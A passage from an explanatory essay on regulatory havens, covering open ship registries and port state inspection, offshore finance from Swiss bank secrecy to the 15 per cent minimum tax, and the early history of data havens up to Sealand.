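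At that level the treasury gets about $2,300 a year for each of its roughly 6,000 ships, though owners pay more than this in total. A change to the management contract under President George Weah was meant to raise the Liberia Maritime Authority's share of the revenue from 25 to 30 per cent, according to the Liberian Observer's *Senate Grants Pres. Weah's Request, Amends LISCR Deal*. In allAfrica's *Researcher George Tengbeh Calls for Transparency, Jobs* (2026), the labour researcher complains that only LISCR and the Maritime Authority have complete records of what the register collects and spends. He estimates maritime revenue of $30 million for 2026, about twice what the government's figures suggest for the previous two years. He also wants the legislature to find out how many Liberians work on the ships, because many people struggle to name even one who does.

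Shipowners may trust Liberia's flag because LISCR depends on the register's income and owners can leave as quickly as they left Panama. Romano argued that Delaware's promises to companies are credible because the state depends on their taxes, which supply more than a quarter of its net general revenue. Her argument can't explain owners' trust in Liberia's flag, because Liberia's budget depends far less on ships.

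The register also gives Liberia influence at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes the global rules for shipping. The IMO bases its members' dues largely on tonnage. Liberia paid £5.95 million for 2026, about 15 per cent of the IMO's budget and more than any other country, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Pays £5.95 Million to Imo, Remains Largest Funder* (2026). Countries with half of the world's gross tonnage can also block an amendment to the annexes of the main convention on pollution from ships by objecting to it, as UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) explains. The three largest open registries together have about 40 per cent of world tonnage, by Clarksons' figures.

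### Inspection by port states

The international conventions left enforcement to the flag state, and many of the new flag states had no inspectors. The wrecks of three Liberian-flagged tankers made the consequences obvious. The *Torrey Canyon* spilled its oil off Britain in 1967, the *Argo Merchant* off Massachusetts in 1976 and the *Amoco Cadiz* off Brittany in 1978. Britain, the United States and France had no say in how Liberia supervised its ships.

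But these countries controlled their own ports. In 1982, 14 European governments signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, in which each agreed to inspect a set proportion of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Carlisle calls it the first successful international system of port state control, in which countries inspect foreign ships that enter their ports and can detain them. Other regions later set up similar systems.

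An inspector starts with the ship's certificates and general condition, and looks more closely if something seems wrong. If the ship has a dangerous defect, the inspector detains it until the owner has repaired the defect. All the member countries share a database of inspection results. Every year the Paris organisation compares each flag's detentions with its inspections over the previous three years, and uses the results to place flags on a white, grey or black list. A ship's risk rating depends partly on its flag's record. Low-risk ships can go two years or more without a routine inspection, whereas high-risk ships face one about every six months.

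The lists meant that a bad flag could cost a shipowner money. Suppose the bulk carrier in the earlier example earns $15,000 a day. A four-day detention then costs its owner $60,000, nearly 11 times Panama's annual charge, before any repairs. Because inspectors pay more attention to every ship under a bad flag, the owner of a sound ship has a reason to leave a register that admits unsafe ones. A register that wants owners of sound ships therefore has to reject some unsafe ships.

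Port states required ships entering their ports to meet international standards. They could do this without challenging the right of Liberia or Panama to register anyone's ship.

### Second registers

Losing ships to foreign registers also hurt traditional maritime countries economically. When a Norwegian owner moved a ship to Liberia's register, Norway lost the tax and the seafarers' jobs, and it might eventually lose the brokers, insurers and managers who served the fleet. Between 1984 and 1998, 11 countries responded by setting up or using a second register with easier terms than their ordinary one. Norway, Denmark, Germany and Italy opened theirs at home. Others used a territory or another country. Britain, for example, used the Isle of Man, Portugal used Madeira, and France used the Kerguelen Islands, near Antarctica.

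Second registers let owners hire all or most of their crew abroad, often from low-income countries such as the Philippines, while keeping the national flag or that of a dependency. They also lowered taxes, and some weakened the unions' right to represent the crew. Carlisle found that some kept a national fleet from disappearing, while others did little for their shipping industry. A few were run well enough to attract foreign owners and became open registries themselves. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which brings together seafarers' and dockers' unions from around the world, declared several second registers flags of convenience.

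Competition between ship registers lowered taxes on shipowners and weakened rules that reserved jobs for a country's own seafarers, but safety standards rose where port inspectors could detain bad ships. A Dutch inspector can reject a faulty lifeboat, but has no reason to care whether the owner pays tax in Norway or employs Norwegians. Since 2013 inspectors have also enforced an international labour convention that covers matters such as hours of work and unpaid wages, though it does not entitle Filipino sailors to the same pay as Norwegians.

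### Whether the large registers improved

The International Chamber of Shipping publishes an annual table that scores flag states on 19 criteria, including their detention records and the treaties they have ratified. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark, as did Greece, Japan and China. The Chamber represents national shipowners' associations, whose members include owners who use these flags, but the detention records come from port authorities.

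Liberia's fleet is also fairly new, with ships averaging 12.6 years old against 19.5 for Panama's, and the register attracted 28 per cent of newly built tonnage over two recent years. Newer ships tend to be safer, whatever flag they fly, so some of Liberia's good record may reflect the ships it attracts rather than its supervision.

Accidents have become much rarer. The International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, an industry body that helps with clean-ups, recorded about 25 large oil spills a year in the 1970s and about two a year in the 2010s. Double hulls, stricter conventions and port inspections contributed. The decline shows that shipping could become safer while most of the fleet moved to open registries, though it doesn't prove that those registries supervise ships well.

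Unions dispute whether this is an improvement for crews. The ITF calls a flag a flag of convenience mainly when the ship's real owner is in another country, because the crew then have no national union or government with much power over their employer. It counted 312 ships whose owners abandoned the crew in 2024, often without wages or food, and found that about 90 per cent of them flew such flags. Open registries have a large share of the world fleet, but well below 90 per cent. Many of the abandoned ships were on small registers that do poorly in the port states' lists, so the figure is weaker evidence about Liberia than about the trade in flags as a whole.

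### The Federal Maritime Commission inquiry

In May 2025 the US Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates shipping in American foreign trade, opened an investigation into flags of convenience. Its order, *Investigation Into Flags of Convenience and Unfavorable Conditions* (2025), accused some countries of a "race to the bottom" in which they compete for fees by registering ships with little or no oversight. The Commission also argued that the IMO cannot stop this because it cannot penalise flag states, and that naming bad registers often leads to more concealment.

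One of the order's main examples linking flags of convenience to accidents was wrong. The order described the *Dali*, the container ship that brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024, as registered in the Marshall Islands and flagged in Singapore. The ship had left the Marshall Islands register in 2016 and was wholly Singaporean at the time of the crash (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2025). The Marshall Islands registry wrote in to correct this.

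The Commission received about 40 comments. Seafarers' unions in Canada, the United States, Finland, Pakistan, Brazil and India supported it, many of them in nearly identical letters that cited low wages, poor conditions and unfair competition. Cyprus objected to the ITF's calling it a flag of convenience, and the International Chamber of Shipping warned against using the ITF's criteria. Liberia's registry argued that a rule requiring a national link no longer separates good registers from bad, since some open registers now have some of the best records.

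Liberia has the stronger argument on ship safety, because port inspections test this fairly directly and its flag passes. The unions' complaint about wages applies even to a well-run open registry, because it still lets an owner replace an expensive crew with a cheaper one, which is the reason many owners use it.

By September 2025 the Commission had held no hearings and had not proposed action against any country. But if it finds that a foreign flag harms American trade, it can ask for the flag's ships to be refused entry to US ports. Like the European inspectors, it would then use control of the ports to put pressure on a register it does not govern.

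### Sanctioned tankers and false flags

Port inspections can't do much about ships that avoid the ports that carry them out. Since Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022, a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with hidden owners has carried that oil. Similar ships were already doing this for Iran and Venezuela. Many load in the sanctioned country, switch off their tracking signals, transfer oil at sea and unload where nobody enforces the sanctions.

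The large open registries have removed many of these ships, partly under American pressure. Panama's age limit is one attempt to keep them out. As the large registries became stricter, the owners moved these ships to smaller registers with less to lose, and a tanker may now change flag several times in a year. The average standard of open registries can therefore rise while the most dangerous ships get less supervision than before.

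Some owners now forge registration certificates, or buy them from fraudsters who pose as a country's official register. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group that tracks Russian oil exports, counted 113 Russian shadow tankers that flew a false flag at some point in the first nine months of 2025. Checking certificates can be difficult because an inspector needs to know who is entitled to issue them for each country. The IMO asked governments for this information in 2019, but only 62 member states had supplied it by January 2025, according to the Federal Maritime Commission. The IMO is now drafting non-binding guidelines on registration.

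Flying a false flag is risky because it leaves a ship legally stateless, so no flag state is entitled to object if the ship is boarded. In December 2025 US forces seized the tanker *Skipper* off Venezuela with a cargo of Venezuelan crude. The tanker was flying Guyana's flag, but Guyana's maritime authority said it had never registered the ship.

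## Offshore finance from the 1920s

Offshore finance means holding money, or legal title to property, for people who live elsewhere. It became a large business around the time Panama opened its ship register, because rich Europeans had begun to owe substantial taxes. Before the First World War, France taxed income from shares and bonds at about 4 per cent and Britain at about 5 per cent. Farquet (2022), in *Attractive Sources*, argues that tax havens were almost useless at such rates, because hardly anyone had a reason to move a fortune abroad. The war left governments with enormous debts, and they raised taxes on income and wealth to pay them.

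### Swiss bank secrecy

Switzerland had stayed out of the First World War and kept its taxes low. Foreigners held about 2 billion Swiss francs there before 1914 and between 10 and 20 billion by 1920, according to estimates gathered in *The Rise of the Swiss Tax Haven in the Interwar Period* (Farquet, 2012). Most of the money was French and German. The Swiss franc also attracted foreigners because it held its value, while the French franc lost eight-ninths of its value between the wars and hyperinflation destroyed the German mark in 1922 and 1923.

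The historian Sébastien Guex dates the haven earlier, arguing in *Emergence of the Swiss Tax Haven, 1816–1914* that Switzerland already had the necessary characteristics on the eve of the war. He and Farquet may both be right, because Guex dates the features of a haven and Farquet dates foreigners' reason to use one. The jump in foreign money supports Farquet on when the business became important.

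At first, Swiss bankers kept their clients' secrets by custom and under civil law. In 1932 French police raided the Paris premises of a Basel bank and found the names of more than a thousand French clients, including politicians and generals, who were hiding income from the tax office. The Depression had weakened the Swiss banks, and the public wanted the state to supervise them. The historian Stephen Mihm describes the Banking Act of 1934 as a bargain in which the banks accepted more federal oversight and Article 47 made it a crime to reveal a client's identity to a foreign government. In *The Origins of the Swiss Banking Secrecy Law* (2000), Guex rejects the popular story that Switzerland passed the law to protect the savings of Jews persecuted by the Nazis.

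Under Article 47, a Swiss banker who answered a French tax inspector's questions could go to prison. The inspector couldn't get much help from the Swiss government either, because Switzerland gave other countries legal assistance only for crimes, and Swiss law treated a failure to declare income as an administrative matter.

France and Germany never agreed to any of this, but they had no effective way to stop it. Swiss officials defended their banks at League of Nations talks on tax evasion in the 1920s. Britain might have pressed them harder, but Farquet found that its tax officials and financiers wanted different things, and Britain also gave tax relief on foreigners' money.

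Controls on the movement of money did hurt the havens, because secrecy was of little use to customers who couldn't get their money out of their own countries. From 1931 many governments restricted what their residents could send abroad. Farquet's later paper finds that havens declined from the late 1930s until the mid-1950s, even though taxes in the large countries rose again.

### Dollars in London

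The London dollar market, usually called the Eurodollar market, needed no new law. In the 1950s US rules capped the interest that American banks could pay on deposits, but the cap didn't apply to a British bank that accepted dollars in London. The economic historian Catherine Schenk traced the market's beginnings to Midland Bank. In 1955 Midland offered 1⅞ per cent on 30-day dollar deposits, when the American limit was 1 per cent. It exchanged the dollars for pounds and agreed in advance to buy the dollars back. The pounds cost Midland about 4 per cent, half a percentage point less than the Bank of England's own lending rate.

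The Bank of England noticed and let Midland continue. Britain strictly controlled the movement of pounds but did not extend these controls to dollars that one foreigner lent to another through London. In 1957, Britain restricted the use of pounds in trade between other countries, and London's banks financed the trade in dollars instead.

The early depositors included Soviet-owned banks, which feared that the United States might freeze dollars kept in New York. American companies and banks followed in the 1960s, after Washington taxed purchases of foreign securities and limited lending abroad. The United States could have forbidden its banks to take part, but it mostly tolerated the market, which gave foreigners another reason to hold dollars. In 1981 it let banks in the United States keep separate books for foreign customers, free of some domestic rules. Norway and Denmark soon did something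 similar for shipowners by creating second registers.

### Cayman trusts and funds

A London branch was expensive for a small American bank. From 1969 the Federal Reserve let banks open "shell" branches in the Caribbean, where they could book foreign deposits while staff in the United States did the work. The Cayman Islands, a British colony of about 10,000 people, had prepared for this kind of business with a banking law in 1966 and a trusts law in 1967.

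In a trust, an owner hands property to a trustee, who holds it for the benefit of other people, such as the owner's children. The former owner no longer has legal title, so taxes on that person's income or estate may not apply to the property. The Cayman law also exempted some trusts for up to 50 years from any tax that the islands might introduce later. Wealthy families in Britain and North America were among those who set up trusts there. In 1976 a US grand jury summoned a Cayman banker passing through Miami airport to testify about his clients. The islands responded by making it a crime to disclose information about clients.

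Britain could have overruled these laws but let them stand. Its Treasury and tax officials worried about lost revenue, but others in government hoped that finance would spare Britain the cost of supporting the colony.

Investment funds later became the Cayman Islands' best-known product. A manager in New York might run a fund for a Japanese insurer, a Swiss pension scheme and an American university. If the fund were an ordinary US company, it would owe American corporate tax before its investors received anything. A Cayman fund owes no Cayman tax, and each investor pays whatever its own country charges. The university also benefits because American charities usually owe tax on profits from investing borrowed money, but generally not if they own shares in a foreign company that does the borrowing. Congress has known about this for decades and has not changed it.

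Chinese technology companies use the Cayman Islands to sell shares to foreigners despite China's restrictions on foreign ownership of internet businesses. Foreigners buy shares in a Cayman company that controls the restricted Chinese business through contracts. The Chinese government has tolerated this arrangement since about 2000. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all have Cayman charters. All three now develop AI models, so some AI developers are already incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but Chinese regulators still control what they do in China.

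### The British Virgin Islands company

The British Virgin Islands (BVI) had a modest business registering companies that foreigners used to invest in the United States under a favourable tax treaty. After the United States ended the treaty in the early 1980s, lawyers on the islands, helped by one from New York, drafted the International Business Companies Act of 1984, borrowing heavily from Delaware's company law.

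Under the act, a company paid no local tax, filed no accounts and had no public list of directors or shareholders. One person could own and run it. It could issue bearer shares, which belonged to whoever held the paper certificate. Government fees for an ordinary company were about $300 a year.

Hong Kong families and businesses bought many of these companies in the years before Britain returned the city to China in 1997. Other business came from Panama, where a political crisis and American sanctions drove customers away in the late 1980s. Britain, which was responsible for the islands' foreign relations, allowed the trade. China accepted it too, and for years the BVI was one of the largest recorded sources of foreign investment in China, although much of the money came from Hong Kong or from China itself.

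A BVI company was especially useful when combined with the older products. A Swiss account in the company's name hid the customer even from some of the bank's staff, and a Cayman trust could own the company's shares. An investigator then had to get answers from all three jurisdictions. Company fees became a large part of the BVI government's income. Dharmapala (2023), in *Overview of the Characteristics of Tax Havens*, suggests that small jurisdictions' promises of low tax may be more credible partly because they rely on such fees.

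### How a company shifts profit

Dharmapala distinguishes between the use of tax havens by individuals and by multinational companies. An individual with a secret account is usually breaking the law at home and depends on the haven to keep the account hidden. A multinational usually acts lawfully and discloses its haven subsidiaries where securities law requires it to, so it needs a low tax rate much more than secrecy.

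Suppose a drug company has its laboratories, factories and head office in a country that taxes profits at 25 per cent. Its patents earn $100 million a year, on which it owes $25 million. The company sells the patents to a subsidiary in a zero-tax haven, then pays the subsidiary $100 million a year in royalties, which it deducts from its taxable profits. It saves $25 million a year without moving its scientists or machines. The haven collects perhaps a few thousand dollars in fees, and local lawyers and directors earn a little more.

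The arm's length principle in tax law is meant to prevent this by requiring companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would. If the subsidiary had paid a full market price for the patents, the home country could have taxed the company's gain on the sale. But that price is hard to establish, because nobody else sells the same patent and the company can transfer it before anyone knows what it is worth. *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* (Gidron, Wier and Zucman) lists algorithms among the assets that companies move in this way, along with patents, trademarks and logos. Groups also shift profit by misstating the prices of goods sold between their companies, or by having the subsidiary in the haven lend to the others and collect interest.

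### How much profit and wealth is offshore

Gidron and colleagues estimate that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion to havens in 2023, or 34 per cent of the profits they booked outside their home countries, up from 4 per cent in 1975. The lost tax equalled 7.6 per cent of the world's corporate tax receipts.

The method compares profits with wages. In Ireland, foreign-owned firms booked profits equal to 667 per cent of their wage bills in 2023. The figure for local firms was about 50 per cent in 2015, the year researchers used for the first such comparison. A foreign firm that pays €10 million in wages would therefore be expected to earn about €5 million in profit. If it books €67 million, the method counts the other €62 million as shifted. A foreign drug factory may really be more profitable than an Irish bakery, which would make the estimate too high. According to the paper, however, earlier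 tests found that differences in industry, equipment and research spending did not explain the gap.

Ireland received the most shifted profit in 2023, at $184 billion, followed by the Netherlands with $164 billion and Singapore with $132 billion. These countries have large workforces and real industries, unlike a typical island haven.

Individuals' offshore wealth is harder to see, and economists estimate it from a mismatch between the assets and liabilities that countries record. If a French resident keeps American shares in a Swiss bank, American statisticians record a liability to a foreigner, but French statisticians don't know about the shares and Swiss statisticians correctly leave them out. Recorded liabilities therefore exceed recorded assets worldwide. Faye and colleagues use this gap and data on bank deposits to calculate how much households hold offshore. Oxfam puts the total for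 2023 at $13.25 trillion, or about 12.5 per cent of world GDP. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) reports that offshore wealth has stayed at about 7 per cent of households' financial wealth since 2001.

Holding money abroad is legal if the owner declares it, so the untaxed part of offshore wealth must be smaller than the total. Tax Justice Network's *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025) puts undeclared wealth at $13.6 trillion, while Oxfam's *$3.55 trillion may be hidden in offshore tax havens* gives the figure in its title for 2024. Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against havens, also starts from the gap in the world's accounts, and its total is about as large as Oxfam's figure for all offshore wealth, declared or not. Treating all offshore wealth as undeclared was a reasonable approximation in 2007, when owners hid more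 than 90 per cent of it from their tax authorities. The resulting estimate is probably far too high now that banks report most of these accounts.

### Blacklists

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published a list of 35 tax havens in 2000 and threatened them with sanctions. The following year a new American administration refused to support any effort to tell countries what tax rates to set. The OECD then asked the havens mainly to promise to share information, and they came off the list one by one as they agreed. By 2017 only Trinidad and Tobago remained on it.

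The European Union started its own list that year. Member states must apply at least one of four penalties to dealings with a listed place, and one of these is to deny tax deductions for payments made there. If the drug company's home country refused to let it deduct royalties paid to a listed haven, the $100 million would be taxable at home again and the company would lose the entire $25 million saving.

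But listed jurisdictions hold only about 1 per cent of multinationals' foreign profits, according to *Effective Tax Blacklists* (Laffitte and Montagner, 2025). The EU does not screen its own members, so Ireland and the Netherlands cannot appear on the list. The paper cites work by Matthew Collin that compared listed countries with similar ones that narrowly avoided listing. The listed countries were more likely to join international tax negotiations and to limit some unfair practices, but Collin found no significant change in profit shifting or offshore wealth.

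Penalties can work when they reach the right companies. In 2015 Ecuador imposed a surtax on firms whose ultimate owners were in a blacklisted jurisdiction. Almost all of those firms switched to owners elsewhere, and their reported profits and tax bills rose. Fear of a bad reputation has also had some effect, especially in havens that serve large institutions. The Cayman Islands and Mauritius changed their rules in the 2000s before suffering any economic loss.

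### Automatic exchange of bank information

For a long time, a tax office that wanted information from a foreign bank had to name a taxpayer it already suspected. After the financial crisis of 2008, large countries pushed havens into signing many agreements on these terms, but the agreements had limited effect because secret accounts are meant to avoid suspicion.

The United States took a different approach in 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act. A foreign bank must report its American customers every year or lose 30 per cent of certain payments it receives from the United States. Almost every bank agreed. Because foreign banks needed access to its financial markets, the United States could do this without first persuading Switzerland to abandon secrecy. Port inspectors have similar power over unsafe ships, which they can detain because the ships need to use their ports.

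More than 100 jurisdictions then adopted the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD wrote in 2014. Under the standard, a bank in Singapore finds out where each customer lives. If a Danish resident has an account, the bank reports the balance and income to Singapore's tax authority, which sends the information to Denmark. If a private company with no real business of its own holds the account, the bank must look for the person who controls the company. Most countries, including Switzerland, began exchanging this information in 2017 or 2018.

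In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) matched the roughly 650,000 reports that Denmark received each year to Danish tax returns and bank transfers. They estimate that Danes had brought home about 40 per cent of the wealth that would have stayed hidden without the exchange, and had begun declaring another 20 per cent. Tax inspectors could now detect a further 10 per cent, though they would have to audit people to collect the tax. Together, these effects shrink the offshore tax gap by about 70 per cent.

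About 30 per cent of the wealth remained out of reach. The researchers also looked at Danes who had transferred money to or from their own foreign accounts, and in nearly 30 per cent of cases Denmark had received no report from the bank. Denmark can't audit a bank in Singapore, and Singapore loses no tax if the bank is careless. Liberia was in a similar position when it policed ships that never visited its ports.

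Other countries changed in the same direction. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation*, found that Norwegians who became rich after the exchange began were much less likely to move money to offshore banks. *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, found that South African taxpayers with foreign income became notably more compliant, but still far from fully so. Coverage also varies. Boas, Collin and colleagues, in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, estimate that the system captures 38 to 93 per cent of offshore wealth in the countries with the most detailed data.

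The largest gap in the system is the United States, which receives information from nearly every other country but has not joined the common standard. Under its own agreements, it sends much less information than it receives, and American banks don't have to report the real owner of an account held in a company's name. Godar and Vergara report that Latin Americans keep 44 per cent of their offshore wealth in the United States. Many poor countries are also left out, because a country must be able to send data to receive it. The system covers nearly all the offshore wealth of Europeans, but misses 37 per cent for people in sub-Saharan Africa and 48 per cent for people in the Middle East and North Africa.

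### Rules requiring staff and premises

Since 2019 Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, the BVI, Jersey and several other havens have required certain companies to have adequate staff, spending and premises locally. They passed these "economic substance" laws to stay off the EU's blacklist. The laws cover activities such as banking, insurance, shipping and holding patents, and require much less of a company that only owns shares.

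In the patent example, the subsidiary would now need qualified people in the haven to manage the patents. Hiring ten at $200,000 each and spending $500,000 on offices would cost $2.5 million a year, which would still leave the company $22.5 million better off. A rule like this can force a mailbox company with little income to close, but a large multinational may be able to comply cheaply. The company could also move its patents to a larger low-tax country where it already has employees, such as Ireland.

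Nobody has isolated the effect of these substance laws on profit shifting. Gidron and colleagues find that the share of foreign profits going to havens grew by 0.7 percentage points a year before 2015 and fell by 0.3 points a year afterwards. American multinationals account for the whole decline since 2018. The share of their foreign profits going to havens fell from more than 50 per cent to 41 per cent by 2023, after a US tax law of December 2017 cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 per cent and made profit shifting less rewarding. The share for other multinationals rose from 27 to 31 per cent. Substance laws apply to both groups, so they are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

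The OECD generally accepts a very low tax rate if real activity accompanies it. Laffitte and Montagner object that this may encourage firms to move jobs as well as profits. Rules that require real activity make a haven more like an ordinary low-tax country, and its neighbours may lose more to such a country than to a haven that hosts only mailbox companies.

### The 15 per cent minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million. The EU, Britain, Japan and others began applying it in 2024. When a multinational pays less than the minimum in a haven, another country collects the difference as a top-up tax.

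Suppose the drug company is large enough for the rules to apply. Its subsidiary still earns $100 million and pays nothing to the haven, but the company's home country now charges a 15 per cent top-up tax on that income, or $15 million. The company would have paid $25 million without the subsidiary, so its saving falls from $25 million to $10 million. If the home country doesn't collect the top-up tax, other countries where the group operates can collect it under a second rule. The haven can't block either tax, because each country is taxing companies in its own territory.

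Employing real staff in the haven reduces the tax bill slightly. The rules exempt profit equal to a percentage of payroll plus a percentage of the value of physical assets. The payroll rate is 9.4 per cent in 2026 and falls to 5 per cent by 2033. With a payroll of $2 million, the drug company could exempt $188,000 of profit in 2026 and save about $28,000 in tax. A company with factories in the haven could exempt much more.

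The haven can collect the $15 million itself if it introduces a domestic top-up tax, because the rules give the first claim to the country where the profit is booked. The company's total bill stays the same, so the higher tax gives it no reason to leave, and the haven can earn millions from a subsidiary that used to bring in a few thousand dollars in fees. Bermuda introduced a 15 per cent corporate tax for large multinationals in 2025, and Singapore, Hong Kong and the Bahamas adopted domestic top-ups. Ireland, which had long charged 12.5 per cent, expects the higher rate to bring in €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

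It is too early to measure how much profit shifting the tax prevents, because Gidron and colleagues' data series ends in 2023. Investors took the tax seriously, and Laffitte and Montagner cite an estimate that the announcement reduced the market value of affected companies by at least $112 billion.

### The exemption for American groups

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied top-up taxes to American companies. In June 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exempt groups with an American parent. On 5 January 2026, 147 countries and jurisdictions adopted the resulting "side-by-side" package, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025).

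The package exempts American groups from the two rules that let other countries tax profits booked in a haven, as Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains. The justification is that the United States already taxes its companies' foreign profits sufficiently. According to the accounting firm RSM, the exemption covers financial years starting in 2026 or later, and only the United States qualified when the package was adopted. Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, says American groups still face the full rules for 2024 and 2025 and must keep paying domestic top-up taxes, such as Ireland's.

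The exemption changes the example if the drug company is American. The US minimum tax on foreign profits is about 12.6 per cent from 2026, before credits for foreign taxes. On $100 million in a haven without a domestic top-up, the company would owe the United States about $12.6 million instead of $21 million at the ordinary federal rate, saving $8.4 million. In a haven with a domestic top-up, it would pay $15 million there and probably nothing more at home, saving only $6 million. American groups therefore have a reason to prefer havens without a top-up. The American tax also combines profits from different countries, so a group that pays high taxes in Germany may owe less than 12.6 per cent on what it books in a haven.

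The minimum tax has survived in a weaker form. According to Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026), the EU confirmed that the exemption applies under its own rules. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, published in September 2026, reports that Trump had dropped his threat and that several other countries had moved ahead with the tax. The OECD's members and partners have promised to review whether the exemption gives American groups an unfair advantage.

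Small havens such as the Cayman Islands could not block the minimum tax, but the United States won an exemption within a year of leaving the agreement. A large state can thus protect its companies from other countries' top-up taxes.

### The dispute over harm

Critics of havens start with lost revenue. Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) estimates that governments would collect $394 billion more a year if profit shifting ended. A 25 per cent tax on all of the $1,038 billion in shifted profit that Gidron and colleagues estimate would raise only about $260 billion, so Tax Justice Network must be counting more profit or a larger change in the rules. Even the lower figure is a large sum, which governments must replace by taxing someone else or spending less.

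Tax Justice Network wants a UN tax convention to divide a multinational's profit according to where it really does business. A haven with no factories, staff or customers would then receive none of the drug company's $100 million, whatever the contracts said. Negotiations on the convention began in 2025 and will probably continue through 2027. The EU and Britain oppose the proposed text on profit shifting, although the network expects them to gain the most from it.

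Critics also complain about who benefits. In Denmark, the richest 0.1 per cent owned most of the money that people brought home. Residents of low-income countries hold about 11 per cent of their financial wealth offshore, a larger share than residents of rich countries do, and tax authorities in low-income countries are the least likely to receive reports about it.

Defenders reply that havens make investment easier. The Cayman fund in the earlier example lets Japanese, Swiss and American investors put money into one business without paying an extra layer of tax or relying on the courts of another investor's country. Some economists also argue that profit shifting protects jobs in high-tax countries, because the drug company might build its next factory elsewhere if it had to pay the full 25 per cent on its patent income. There is some evidence for this. The economist Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato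 found that American companies cut investment and employment at home after Congress abolished a tax break for their profits in Puerto Rico. But his study measures the effect of abruptly removing one tax break, and does not show that a haven is the cheapest way to encourage investment. A government could instead give a tax credit for the factory itself, which would tie the subsidy directly to the investment.

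Morriss and Ku argue in *Evolving Networks* that the usual picture of tax havens as secretive islands is out of date. Tax authorities exchanged data on 123 million accounts worth €12 trillion in 2022, and the Cayman Islands' automatic exchange received the highest rating for effectiveness that year. Most havens have abolished bearer shares and license the firms that set up companies. The evidence from Denmark and Norway supports much of this argument. Faye and colleagues add that offshore wealth has stayed stable despite the new reporting, so tax evasion can't be the main reason people hold it today.

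Companies' use of havens was mostly lawful and visible all along, so good reporting doesn't resolve the complaint about it. A haven can earn the top rating for exchanging bank data and still charge no tax on the drug company's patents. But the defenders have a strong argument on secrecy, because the Cayman Islands now send foreign tax authorities more complete information about accounts held by those countries' residents than the United States does.

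## Data havens and online gambling from the 1970s to the 2010s

A data haven is a place meant to put data and online services beyond the reach of other countries' laws. The term is modeled on "tax haven", and officials used it as a warning before anyone tried to build a data haven. During the 1970s companies and government agencies were moving personal records from paper to computers, and European governments began to limit which records could be kept. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. These laws covered databases inside the country, so a company could try to avoid them by keeping its database somewhere else.

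*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) mentions an association of German detective agencies that decided to move its database to Luxembourg. In 1978 Adrian Norman, a British management consultant, wrote a spoof feasibility study for "Project Goldfish", a business that would guard clients' data as discreetly as a Swiss bank guarded their money. He predicted that small countries would be willing to host it.

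Governments responded by regulating the export of data. Sweden made companies get a licence before sending personal records abroad, and its regulator turned down some transfers to Britain, which had no data protection law. This could work because the exporting company stayed in Sweden, where the regulator could punish it regardless of the receiving country's laws.

In 1981 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened a data protection treaty for signature. Countries that joined had to protect personal data at home, and in exchange other members could not normally block transfers to them on privacy grounds. Members could still stop data from passing through a treaty country to a country outside the treaty. British companies feared losing data-processing work from the rest of Europe, which helped persuade a reluctant government to pass the Data Protection Act of 1984. Access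 to its neighbours' data was apparently worth more to Britain than the business it might have attracted with lax privacy rules. The EU's 1995 directive went further and generally barred transfers to countries without adequate protection.

### Fiction and the cypherpunks

Many people who took up the idea in the 1990s feared governments more than they feared companies with databases. They had read about data havens in novels. In Bruce Sterling's *Islands in the Net* (1988), Grenada, Singapore and Cyprus store personal data that companies elsewhere are not allowed to keep. Neal Stephenson's *Cryptonomicon* (1999) follows entrepreneurs who build a data haven in Kinakuta, an invented oil-rich sultanate whose ruler promises to give up all power over information.

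The cypherpunks, a loose group of libertarian programmers, hoped eventually to do without physical data havens. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and an anonymous remailer forwards an email without the sender's name. If people combined these tools with untraceable electronic money, a government that banned a document could not find out who had published or bought it. Timothy May, a leading cypherpunk writer, demonstrated the idea in 1993 with BlackNet, an anonymous market for any kind of information. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning objected that such systems would also help tax evaders, money launderers and contract killers.

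In theory, a server's location would no longer matter, but the tools were not ready, and a physical haven looked like a substitute. In a Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, Grimmelmann says the early corporate documents of HavenCo, the best-known data haven company, show that its founders wanted only a temporary home until encryption became universal.

### Sealand

HavenCo chose a British anti-aircraft platform seven miles off Felixstowe, on England's east coast. Its deck measures 120 by 50 feet and sits on two hollow concrete towers. About 120 men lived on the platform during the Second World War, and Britain abandoned it in 1948.

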